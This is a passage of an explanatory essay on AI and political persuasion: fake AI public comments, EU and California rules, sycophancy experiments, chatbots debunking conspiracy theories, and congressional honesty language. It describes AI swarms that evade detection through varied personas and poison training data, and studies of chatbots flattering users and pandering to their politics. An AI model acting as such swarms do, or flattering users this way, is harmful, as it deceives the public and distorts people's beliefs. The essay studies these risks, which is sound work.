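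The harm in both cases comes from misusing people's names, and mail-merge software could do that decades ago. AI can word every letter differently, which removes one of the remaining clues that the letters were mass-produced. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote the bill, told Planning Magazine that officials have long treated the effort of writing as a sign that someone cares, and that AI can cut that effort to zero.

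Letters were never a good measure of public opinion. Even if 20,000 different residents had written their own letters, they would have been about one in 850 of the people the district serves. Their letters could show the board that some people cared a lot, but not what most people wanted.

### What swarms would add

In a 2026 article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues warn of malicious AI swarms, which they define as sets of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they say, and adjust to people's reactions. The agents need little human supervision and can work on several platforms at once.

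Older networks of false accounts tended to post the same text at the same time, which is how platforms caught them. A swarm of AI agents could give each account its own slang and posting schedule. One account might spend months discussing football in a local group before it mentioned a housing law, while others made the same point to tenants, landlords and students in different words. A resident in two of these groups would see what looked like agreement among people with nothing in common. The agents could also test thousands of small variations and keep those that drew the most support.

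Schroeder and colleagues describe two further dangers that don't require anyone to believe the agents. A swarm could drive a journalist or politician out of public life with harassment that looks spontaneous. It could also fill websites with false stories intended to end up in chatbots' training data. Schroeder and colleagues suspect a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda already does this, because it copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit.

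Much of this is a forecast, though Anthropic's test of unsupervised influence campaigns suggests the required abilities are developing. Schroeder and colleagues also cite research by Wack and others showing that AI can increase the output of propaganda without making it less credible. Neither study measured how a swarm would affect public opinion.

In the best measurement of an older campaign, Eady and others detected no effect on opinions or turnout from the false Twitter accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2016. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the accounts' posts. Schroeder and colleagues cite this result but argue that human operators were slow and expensive, and that AI removes those limits.

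### The sceptics' reply

AI lets propagandists produce more posts, but *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that volume was not what limited their influence. People already have far more political material than they can read, and they mostly choose what fits their existing views. A propagandist who produces a thousand times more posts still competes for the same few minutes of attention. The paper also reviews the 2024 elections and concludes that AI mattered much less than forecasters feared, and less than politicians' own willingness to mislead.

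Their strongest evidence comes from ordinary campaigns, which spend heavily to get attention. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments and estimated that the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Aggarwal and others showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 online advertisements over eight months in 2020, with minimal effect. Allcott and others removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout, polarization or views of the candidates.

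Simon and Altay don't think repetition helps propagandists either. People tend to believe claims they have heard before, but the effect disappears when they distrust the source. When researchers repeated false statements by Donald Trump, Republicans believed them more and Democrats less.

These results are good reason to doubt that a large volume of posts could change the outcome of a national election. They are less reassuring about false consensus, because accounts that pose as neighbours, unlike advertisements, don't disclose whose side they are on. The experiments measured people's opinions of candidates and policies, and a campaign could mislead people about how many others share those opinions without changing the opinions themselves.

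Attention is also easier to get in some places than in others. The air district's board had 13 voting members, and its staff had a duty to handle public comments, so nobody needed a clever post to get their attention. The users of r/changemyview had likewise asked for replies. If Simon and Altay are right about mass audiences, a sensible propagandist would ignore them and write to a planning board, a small forum or a legislator's office, where a few hundred messages can look like a public outcry.

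Simon and Altay discuss experiments with more than 194,000 people in 40 countries. Participants were good at telling true news from false, but they mostly erred by disbelieving true news. Simon and Altay don't draw this conclusion, but people who hear that the internet is full of AI accounts may similarly doubt that real people are real. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators of AI accounts would even welcome exposure because it spreads this distrust. Plummer expects public comments to become less credible as AI letters multiply. A tenant who writes an honest letter about her rent would then find it harder to get a hearing.

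### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation and requires disclosure in other cases. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law adopted in July 2026, postponed many of the Act's other rules but did not change most of the dates when these rules take effect.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Anyone who supplies or uses the AI system | 2 February 2025 |
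| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system, Article 50 | Suppliers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content so that software can recognize it, Article 50 | Suppliers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Label deepfakes and some AI-written text on public matters, Article 50 | Users of the system | 2 August 2026 |

FEDIL's *AI Act update* gives the February date, and EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* explains the extra four months for older systems. Article 50 also covers systems that recognize emotions. The European Commission has published guidelines on these duties, and there is a voluntary code for marking content, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

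Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only when they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban can apply even if nobody intended these effects.

If someone used AI to forge letters to a European air-quality agency, the letters would be deceptive, but the authorities would still have to link them to a decision and link that decision to significant harm. The South Coast vote shows how difficult that could be, since each board member could cite the cost of the rules or the threat of a lawsuit as the reason for their vote. A small distortion that reached a million readers would be even harder to fit into the definition, because it might not significantly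 harm any one reader.

Disclosure rules avoid these problems of proof because an unlabelled bot breaks them whatever its effect. But a bot that poses as a neighbour is useful only while people think it is real, so labelling it would defeat its purpose. The Zurich researchers worked for a public university and knew that the forum banned undisclosed AI comments, but they broke the rule because following it would have ruined the study. A foreign intelligence service has the same reason to hide its bots and much less to fear from a regulator.

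Marking AI text at the source has a similar weakness. A propagandist can download a model and run it without marking its output, or have a second program reword the text. The labelling rule for text on public matters also has an exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. The Zurich researchers reviewed every comment by hand, so a similar operation might try to use this exception.

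The duties still have some value because they bind the large companies whose chatbots most people use and make it riskier for a legitimate campaign or consultant to hire a supplier of false accounts. But if only honest users label their AI text, readers may start to treat an unlabelled post as proof that a human wrote it.

California's governor signed SB 1159 on 30 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), the law forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person wrote to or appeared before a government agency. AI systems also don't count as members of the public under the state's open meetings and records laws. People may still use AI to help them take part, provided they don't send far more than an ordinary person would. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that such help may be especially valuable to people with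 disabilities.

The new ban might not have covered the case that prompted it. If CiviClick used no AI, as Clevinger says, the ban would not apply to a letter sent in a resident's name without her knowledge, though other laws against fraud or identity theft might. Because such a letter misrepresents the resident whether or not AI wrote it, a ban on submitting comments in someone else's name without permission, by any method, would address the harm better. Investigators would also not have to prove what software wrote the letter.

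Agencies can also check who is writing. The South Coast district is considering a secure website for comments and a test that the sender is human. Such checks would stop the crudest forgeries, but they also add work for the residents officials want to hear from, and Plummer expects them to put some people off. Proving identity is riskier on social media, because dissidents and whistleblowers may need to stay anonymous. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people prove once that they are real and then post without giving a name. They also want platforms to look for accounts that act together suspiciously often. This doesn't depend on the operator's honesty, but it could flag real citizens who organize quickly.

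An agency that wants to know what most residents think could also survey a random sample of them. The agency would choose whom to ask, so an organizer could not change the result by sending more letters. The letters would still be useful for their arguments and local facts, but 20,000 copies of an argument would count no more than one.

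## Chatbots that flatter a belief and chatbots that correct it

A chatbot can strengthen a false belief even when nobody is running a persuasion campaign. Someone who wants the belief to be true asks a leading question, and the chatbot, which tends to agree with its users, supplies reasons. This sycophancy could make self-deception easier. But chatbots have also talked people out of conspiracy theories, which many psychologists thought were almost immune to evidence.

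### Why chatbots agree

Companies train chatbots partly on people's approval. People compare pairs of replies and pick the one they prefer. The company then trains a second program to predict their choices, and adjusts the chatbot until its replies score well with that program. If people tend to pick replies that agree with them, this training makes the chatbot more agreeable, whether or not the company wants that.

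Velez and colleagues found a hint of this pressure in data from their eight-week study. They took 437 messages that had opened conversations with the covert assistant and generated new replies to them under the openly persuasive instruction. They scored both sets of replies with a publicly available program that predicts user approval, and the openly persuasive replies scored 0.41 SD lower. Part of the gap may reflect irrelevance, since people who asked about something else would probably not welcome an argument about basic income.

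*AI Pandering* (2026) describes a test in which software posed as users with different politics and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok. The chatbots shifted their answers to suit each simulated user's ideology, even though the users never named it. Chatbots are also more likely to agree with users in long conversations and when they have stored details about them, according to Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*.

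Chatbots are also more likely to agree with users who offer evidence. Fanous and others tested older models on mathematics and medicine, and Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the models were most likely to adopt a user's wrong answer when the user supported it with what looked like a citation. If the same holds in politics, someone who brings a favourable article to a chatbot is more likely to be told they are right.

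### Confidence without evidence

Suppose a tenant thinks there is a 50% chance that a housing law raised rents. She asks a chatbot, which gives her three separate facts suggesting that it did. If the chatbot searched impartially, and each fact was twice as likely to turn up if the law raised rents, her odds should double three times, from 1:1 to 8:1, which makes her about 89% sure. But if the chatbot picked the facts to fit a view her question hinted at, it would have found three whether or not the law raised rents. She has then learned nothing about the law's effect and should stay at 50%, even if all three facts are true.

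Batista and Griffiths (2026) formalize this argument in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples d from p(d | h*), the distribution expected if the user's hypothesis h* were right. The user mistakes them for a fair sample of the world.

An experiment tested the idea with a puzzle in which people try to discover a hidden rule. With an ordinary GPT chatbot, people's confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points from the first round to the third, though individual changes varied widely (SD 22.7). The ordinary chatbot behaved no differently from one instructed to confirm the user's guess. Another group saw random number sequences that obeyed the true rule, so they encountered numbers they didn't expect.

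*The echo chamber in your pocket*, from the United Nations University, describes a model of a feedback loop in which a user states a hunch, the chatbot affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version. Even a perfectly rational user can become more and more confident of something false in this model. How often this happens to real people depends partly on whether they take the flattery into account.

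### Agreeable and disagreeable chatbots on political issues

The main test on political opinions is Rathje, Ye and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the groups. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o:

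- One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had instructions to validate their view.
- Another discussed it with a chatbot that had instructions to question their view.
- A third used the ordinary chatbot, with no special instructions.
- The control group chatted about owning cats and dogs.

Everyone rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty, both before and after. Iyer reports that, compared with the control group, the agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and the disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. The agreeable chatbot also raised certainty by 4.04 points. The ordinary chatbot did not significantly change extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would.

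The second experiment, with 1,019 people, switched to GPT-5 and to the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, tried to separate the effects of two parts of sycophancy, praise and one-sided facts. Each chatbot either agreed or disagreed with the user, and either gave facts or didn't. Agreeable chatbots left people with more extreme views than disagreeable ones only when the chatbots gave facts. Praise made the conversation more enjoyable but had little effect on people's opinions. This fits the British finding that checkable claims are associated with persuasion.

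The agreeable chatbots also made participants more convinced that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the disagreeable ones highly biased.

The ratings of bias matter more for self-deception than the 2 or 3 points of extremity. Sleat's voter took his facts from his own side and was convinced he had been impartial, but he at least knew which newspapers he was reading. Someone who has just discussed gun control with an agreeable chatbot may sincerely believe they checked their opinion against a neutral source.

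The participants may not have been deceiving themselves, though. Someone who hears three one-sided facts and trusts the source has made an honest error. The candidate who has seen the rent figures would be deceiving herself if she kept asking a chatbot for reasons to distrust them until she stopped believing them.

### Who was right in a quarrel

Many people want to believe they were in the right in a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

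The researchers then ran experiments with 2,405 people. An earlier version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two of them. In one, participants read about a dispute in which most people thought the user was wrong, then an AI reply that either sided with the user or agreed with the majority. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic replies raised people's sense of being in the right by 62% in the imagined dispute and 25% in the real one, and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 28% and 10%.

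Lee told Fortune (2026) that the results did not change when the researchers kept the content the same but made the delivery more neutral. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain much of the effect.

But Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that didn't endorse what the user had done, so the gap could come from the harm of flattery, the benefit of hearing criticism, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a later project that included Cheng and Lee, used a more neutral comparison chatbot, with a second step that removed validating language from its replies. In a study of 1,099 people and a single conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic chatbot did not make users blame the other person more or consider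 that person's perspective less. Blame is a different measure from willingness to repair, so this isn't a strict failure to replicate, but it suggests that criticism explains part of the original difference.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems, many involving something unwise they had done or were considering. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one did not make people rate themselves further above average (0.06 SD, indistinguishable from zero), feel more certain or become less humble about their opinions. The boost to self-ratings that Rathje and colleagues found may therefore be brief or depend on discussing politics.

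Users of the sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with them. Friends are often the people who say that a belief is wrong, so a flattering chatbot could protect a belief by replacing those conversations. The three-week study was too short to show whether this happens.

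### Flattering advice that brought people closer together

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 249 researchers to predict how sycophantic advice would affect people who leaned in opposite directions. About 82% expected the advice to push these people further apart, but it brought them closer together.

In the experiment, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how the stock market would do. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth.

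The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, but some users had probably never thought of the 38% that didn't. On questions with a correct answer, the conversations improved accuracy by 0.12 SD. In the more sycophantic version, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning and the narrowing of differences between people's views almost disappeared, though people still didn't end up further apart than those who had no chatbot.

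Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect some flattery and discount it. In the earlier example, a tenant who knows that the chatbot tends to flatter her would not treat its three facts as the result of an impartial search. Flattery would then mislead people only when they got more of it than they were used to. In support of this, the chatbot narrowed the gap more among people who used AI at least once a week. But people were not randomly assigned to use AI that often, and those who do differ from others in many ways.

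These decisions are also far from party politics. The closest was a question about a hypothetical policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 and cause 10% inflation. Few people's friendships or careers depend on their answer. The results still make it less likely that ordinary chatbots entrench most of what their users think, and they agree with the first political experiment, in which the ordinary chatbot had no significant effect. The danger seems greater when a chatbot leaves out almost all of the opposing case because of its instructions or how the user asks.

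### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists have often explained conspiracy theories by the needs they serve, such as feeling in control or unique. If that is why people believe them, evidence should make little difference. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that previous attempts to change believers' minds had failed because they used generic rebuttals. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people may believe the same one for different reasons.

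Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The AI summarized the theory in a short statement, and they rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Those who rated it below the midpoint did not continue. A randomly chosen group then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which had their reasons and rating and was instructed to persuade them that the theory was unsupported. A control group discussed an unrelated subject. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average, and participants knew they were talking to an AI.

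In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group. About 27% of the people who had discussed their theory dropped below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group. In the second study, belief fell by 12.3 points. Overall, belief fell by about a fifth. In the first study it had not recovered after ten days or two months, and the effect was still 12.7 points when assuming that everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief. The effect of political persuasion in the British experiments, by contrast, shrank by more than half within a month. A rebuttal of someone's own reasons may last longer because few people later hear a reply to it, while they keep hearing political arguments from both sides.

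The journal *Science* later warned readers of the article, in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The corrected data still show a fall in belief of about 20% that persisted for two months, though the figures above for each study come from the original version. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the results in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

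*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the method to some of the oldest and most harmful conspiracy theories. Boissin and others found that the conversations work even when people think the AI is human. A review by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg, cited by Velez and colleagues, found an average effect of 0.45 SD across nine trials. That average is a better guide to what such a conversation can do than the 1.15 and 0.79 SD reported in the two original studies. It is still slightly larger than the 0.36 SD shift that one open conversation produced in opinions on basic income.

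These trials suggest that many believers held a false belief because nobody had given them a good answer to their particular reasons, not because they were deceiving themselves in any deep sense. But about 73% of the people who discussed their theory in the first study still leaned towards it afterwards. Among those who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, the estimated effect was only 5.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4. If wanting to believe protects a belief, that protection should be clearest in this group.

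Paying people to take part is also a problem, because self-deception often works by avoiding evidence, as when a businesswoman stops opening letters from the bank. The researchers paid people to sit through the evidence, which kept them from avoiding it. The trials therefore show that many believers change their minds when they hear a good reply, but not how many would look for one.

### Why the same chatbot can do both

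The simplest difference between the two kinds of chatbot is the instruction they are given. A chatbot that can weaken a false belief can just as well weaken a true one. In the open conversations about basic income, Velez and colleagues had the chatbot argue against whatever the participant thought. It moved supporters away from the policy by 0.42 SD and opponents towards it by 0.22 SD.

A rule that chatbots must be accurate would do more against conspiracy theories than against one-sided political advice. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the debunking chatbot's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. A chatbot limited to true claims would have had a much harder time defending the conspiracy theories, because most of the good evidence is against them. On gun control, plenty of true facts support each side, so an accurate chatbot could still give one-sided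 advice.

Users also influence which facts they hear. Tech Times UK's *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who spent hours discussing his ballot with ChatGPT before the midterms. ChatGPT said it should not tell him how to vote, but he noticed that it spoke well of whatever he leaned towards, and he called it "a people pleaser". Johnson could have asked for the best case against his preferred candidate, but someone who wants to keep a belief has little reason to ask for that.

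### Which chatbot people choose

The evidence supports only part of the argument that if people enjoy flattery and mistake it for neutrality, they will probably choose the flattering chatbot, and companies that want customers will supply it.

People prefer agreement to challenge. Rathje and colleagues found this preference, and so did Ibrahim and colleagues, who had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabelled, and say which they would most like to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance, and the other 45% chose one of the alternatives. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging chatbot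 were more likely to call its advice objective.

People don't seem to want ever more flattery. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model supported the user's leaning more than it opposed it, but this imbalance has shown no upward trend since 2024. Competition may have led companies to offer a moderate amount of flattery because most users like that amount. People who want more can still get it by telling the chatbot what they hope to hear.

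A chatbot that corrects its users might lose some of them and persuade the rest less. People see a chatbot that disagrees with them as biased, and perceived bias weakened persuasion in the experiment with warnings about ChatGPT. The conspiracy trials are more encouraging about the users who stay. Costello and colleagues estimated that belief in conspiracy theories fell by around 10 points even among participants with very little trust in AI.

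Personal advice and small bets may also be poor guides to what people choose in politics, where a voter has little to lose by being wrong. Political conversations are a small part of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Ibrahim and colleagues stopped once people had chosen a chatbot. To find out whether free choice entrenches political beliefs, researchers would have to let people pick their own chatbot and then follow their opinions for months.

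## Sincere speech and accurate speech in the US Congress

A politician can defend a claim by saying how strongly she believes it or by pointing to evidence, and some voters seem to take conviction as the better sign of honesty. In *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts*, Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2023) call appeals to conviction and feeling "belief-speaking" and appeals to evidence "fact-speaking". They measured both in 3,897,032 tweets by members of Congress from 2011 to 2022 and compared them with the quality of the news sources the tweets linked to.

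These styles of speech are not the same as sincerity and accuracy. The candidate with the housing law could write "I feel in my heart that this law has helped tenants" without believing it, or cite figures that turn out to be wrong. The tweets can show only whether politicians who appeal to conviction tend to share worse information.

### Scoring the tweets and their sources

Lasser and colleagues listed words for belief-speaking and fact-speaking, then used software to find related words, for a total of 98. Fifty online raters judged which style each word suggested. They confirmed 61 of the researchers' choices, moved 13 words to the other list and were undecided about 24, which the researchers dropped. That left 37 words per list. The belief-speaking list includes "feel", "guess", "opinion" and "frankly", and the fact-speaking list includes "evidence", "analyze", "proof" and "test".

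Counting these words would miss tweets that express the same attitude in other words. So the researchers used GloVe, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers (a vector), with similar vectors for words that occur in similar contexts. They averaged the vectors of the 37 words into a single vector **d**, and those of the words in a tweet into a vector **t**. The tweet's score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

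**t** · **d** / (|**t**| |**d**|)

The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Longer tweets tended to score higher, and Twitter doubled its length limit in 2017, so the researchers subtracted the score predicted by a tweet's length alone. Every tweet has a score for each style and can score high on both.

In one tweet that scored high on fact-speaking, a Democrat asked a school district to publish the raw data from its lead tests. A Republican mocked the Democrat Adam Schiff's case for impeaching Trump as the product of an active imagination, in a tweet that scored high on belief-speaking. The Republican may have been sincere, but the tweet is more an insult than a statement of conviction.

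Fifty people also rated 60 whole tweets. When a tweet that most raters considered belief-speaking was paired with one that they didn't, the first had the higher belief-speaking score 82% of the time. For fact-speaking the figure is 77%, and guessing would give 50%. However, the researchers picked these tweets from the top and bottom quarters of the scores, so the method is probably less reliable for ordinary tweets.

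They measured the quality of sources using ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites out of 100. A site gets up to 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content and up to 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly. The remaining points are for practices such as correcting errors, labelling advertisements and disclosing who owns the site. NewsGuard rates outlets rather than individual articles, so a true story on a low-rated site counts as low quality. Its ratings covered between 20% and 60% of the links, depending on the year.

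### Both styles became more common

Between 2011–2013 and 2019–2022, the average belief-speaking score rose by about 0.05 in both parties, a large shift equal to about 0.85 standard deviations (SD) across individual politicians. Fact-speaking also rose, by 0.75 SD among Democrats and 0.67 SD among Republicans, so members of Congress did not simply replace evidence with feeling. Both increases were steepest after the 2016 election. Lasser and colleagues suggest that arguments about "fake news" may have caused both, since accusations prompted attempts to correct the record.

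For the Congresses that sat from 2015 to 2018, the researchers could find lists of senators' accounts but not of House members' accounts. Representatives who left before 2019 are therefore mostly missing from the data, and the trend partly reflects the politicians who stayed in Congress.

### A smaller effect than the headline

In the best-known result, a 10% increase in belief-speaking among Republicans was associated with a 12.8-point fall in the quality of the linked source. Democrats showed no such association. A fall of that size would be very large, because with both styles at their average, Democrats' links scored about 94 and Republicans' about 87.

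The figure appears to be ten times too high. The statistical model puts source quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and its coefficient of −0.128 is the change for a rise of 1 in the belief-speaking score. If a 10% increase means a rise of 0.1, the change is:

−0.128 × 0.1 = −0.0128, or about −1.3 points out of 100

Even a rise of 0.1 is a big difference in style, since the standard deviation of politicians' average scores is only about 0.06. The published fact-speaking figures, increases of 2.1 points for Democrats and 10.6 for Republicans, need the same correction.

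Lasser and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second list of source ratings they compiled from academics and fact-checkers. The supplement to their preprint, *From Alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (2022), gives the details. They also scored the text of the linked articles instead of the tweets. The table shows how much source quality, out of 100, changes with a rise of 0.1 in each score.

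| Text scored | Source ratings | Style | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet | NewsGuard | Belief-speaking | 0.0 | −1.3 |
| Tweet | NewsGuard | Fact-speaking | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| Tweet | Second list | Belief-speaking | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| Tweet | Second list | Fact-speaking | +1.0 | +1.4 |
| Linked article | NewsGuard | Belief-speaking | −0.6 | about −6 |
| Linked article | NewsGuard | Fact-speaking | +0.3 | +1.4 |

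Fact-speaking is associated with higher-rated sources in both parties, on both lists of ratings. The difference between the parties on belief-speaking is less certain. On the second list, the association between belief-speaking and source quality is two-thirds as strong among Democrats as among Republicans. This may be because the second list penalizes outlets for political bias, which is not one of NewsGuard's criteria. Democrats who appeal to conviction may link to partisan sites that NewsGuard considers professionally run.

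Belief-speaking also explains little of the 7-point gap between the parties, because Democrats and Republicans used it about equally. By the corrected figure, the rise in belief-speaking over the decade would correspond to a drop of only about 0.7 points in the quality of Republicans' sources. Fewer than 3% of the linked articles the researchers could retrieve came from sites that NewsGuard considers untrustworthy, so most of the variation is between acceptable sources and slightly better ones.

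### What else could explain the link

The researchers acknowledge that their data are observational and can't show that belief-speaking causes politicians to share worse sources. They suggest it could be a "gateway" to low-quality information, but an analysis in their supplement supports another explanation. Among Republicans, negative emotion statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the association between belief-speaking and poor sources. For example, a congressman who wants to attack Joe Biden might pick an angry article from a partisan site and write an angry tweet to go with it. His wish to attack would explain both the style and the source, and rewording the tweet would not improve the source. The researchers think this explanation fits their data better, though the analysis can't settle the matter.

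The source ratings are also controversial because some Republican politicians accuse NewsGuard of bias against conservative outlets, which the company denies. If NewsGuard marked all conservative outlets down equally, Republicans' average score would be too low, but their belief-speaking tweets would not score worse than their other tweets for this reason unless they linked to conservative outlets more often. The second list closely matches NewsGuard's on which sites are unreliable, but both could share a bias.

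Word lists measure style rather than belief, and a cynic can write "I truly believe" without meaning it. This is their most important limitation for questions about sincerity. Belief-speaking scores also had a correlation of only 0.10 with a standard measure of authentic-sounding language, so they may not even capture what sounds sincere.

Newer studies have similar problems. *Epistemic orientation predicts legislative effectiveness among members of the US Congress* (2026) represents intuition with words such as "instinct" and "conviction", but also "fake", "propaganda" and "deception". A politician who accuses an opponent of lying could therefore score as intuitive even when good evidence supports the accusation. The German word list in *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (2026) also counts the words for "propaganda"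 and "dishonesty" as signs of intuition, along with those for "feeling" and "honest".

### Replies follow the style of the tweet

People who reply to politicians seem to adopt the politicians' style. In *Different honesty conceptions align across US politicians' tweets and public replies*, Carrella, Aroyehun and colleagues (2025) studied 97,510 replies to 10,164 tweets by 728 members of Congress, with one reply per person. They subtracted each text's belief-speaking score from its fact-speaking score to see which style it leaned toward.

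Replies tended to lean the same way as the tweets they answered. Among replies to the quarter of Democrats' tweets that leaned most towards belief-speaking, 32% were in the quarter of replies that leaned most towards belief-speaking, and 18% were in the quarter that leaned most towards fact-speaking. Among replies to the quarter of Democrats' tweets that leaned most towards fact-speaking, the shares were 17% and 37% respectively. The pattern was similar but somewhat weaker for Republicans.

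People who like evidence may simply choose to answer politicians who cite it. To check this, the researchers looked at 2,105 people who had answered both kinds of tweet from the same politician. These people also shifted their style by about 0.27 SD to match the tweet.

An experiment gives stronger evidence of cause. The researchers had an AI model write a belief-speaking and a fact-speaking tweet on each of ten political issues, and 394 Americans each replied to one version per issue. The same person's replies leaned about 0.73 standard deviations more towards fact-speaking after fact-speaking tweets than after belief-speaking ones. This shows that a tweet's style affects the style of the replies, but not that people reasoned differently, because someone who answers a tweet about "the data" will probably use the word "data", even to dismiss it.

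On Twitter, replies to fact-speaking tweets were also slightly less hostile, but the experiment did not reproduce this. Carrella and colleagues are therefore unsure whether appeals to evidence calm an argument. They also stress that neither style guarantees the truth, and that a speaker can use the language of evidence to disguise a falsehood.

### Why a speaker who is often wrong can seem honest

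In an NBC poll in April 2018, about 75% of Republicans considered Donald Trump honest. The Washington Post's fact-checkers counted 30,573 false or misleading claims over his first term. *When liars are considered honest* (Lewandowsky, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) argues that this mismatch arises because some people use "honest" to mean accurate and others use it to mean sincere. When Trump claims that vaccines cause autism, he is wrong but may believe it, so voters who care mainly about sincerity can still call him honest.

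This is plausible, but the poll fits other explanations too. The simplest is that many supporters think Trump's claims are true. In August 2023, about 70% of Republican voters still doubted that Biden had legitimately won the 2020 election, and more than half of those doubters thought there was solid evidence that he hadn't. Someone who believes this can call Trump honest and mean that what he says is accurate.

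Some people may also give answers that express loyalty. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants compared photographs of Trump's and Barack Obama's inaugurations and said which showed the larger crowd. Among highly educated Trump supporters, 26% chose Trump's, although its crowd was visibly smaller. Some of them were probably expressing loyalty, and people who call Trump honest in a poll may be doing the same.

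Supporters may also know a statement is false and admire the speaker for making it. Carrella and colleagues cite research in which people who felt shut out by the political establishment saw an obvious liar as an authentic champion of their cause. This authenticity differs from sincerity because the speaker doesn't believe the literal claim. A sincerity detector would identify the lie, but that might not bother the speaker's supporters.

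Lewandowsky and colleagues leave to future research whether people accept falsehoods because they judge honesty by sincerity. Experiments have since tested a related question. *The evolution of truth in political discourse from fact to feeling* reports that people told to judge honesty by sincerity were more willing to accept politicians' violations of democratic norms than people told to judge it by accuracy. The published version, *Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy* (2026), also reports that people tolerated fewer violations when the researchers presented an invented politician as telling untruths. So the standard people use can affect what they tolerate, but accuracy still matters to them, at least when they don't know the politician and have no party loyalty to him.

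Accuracy may matter less when people judge real politicians. Carrella and colleagues cite experiments in which corrections made people less likely to believe Trump's false claims but did not change how they felt about him or whether they planned to vote for him.

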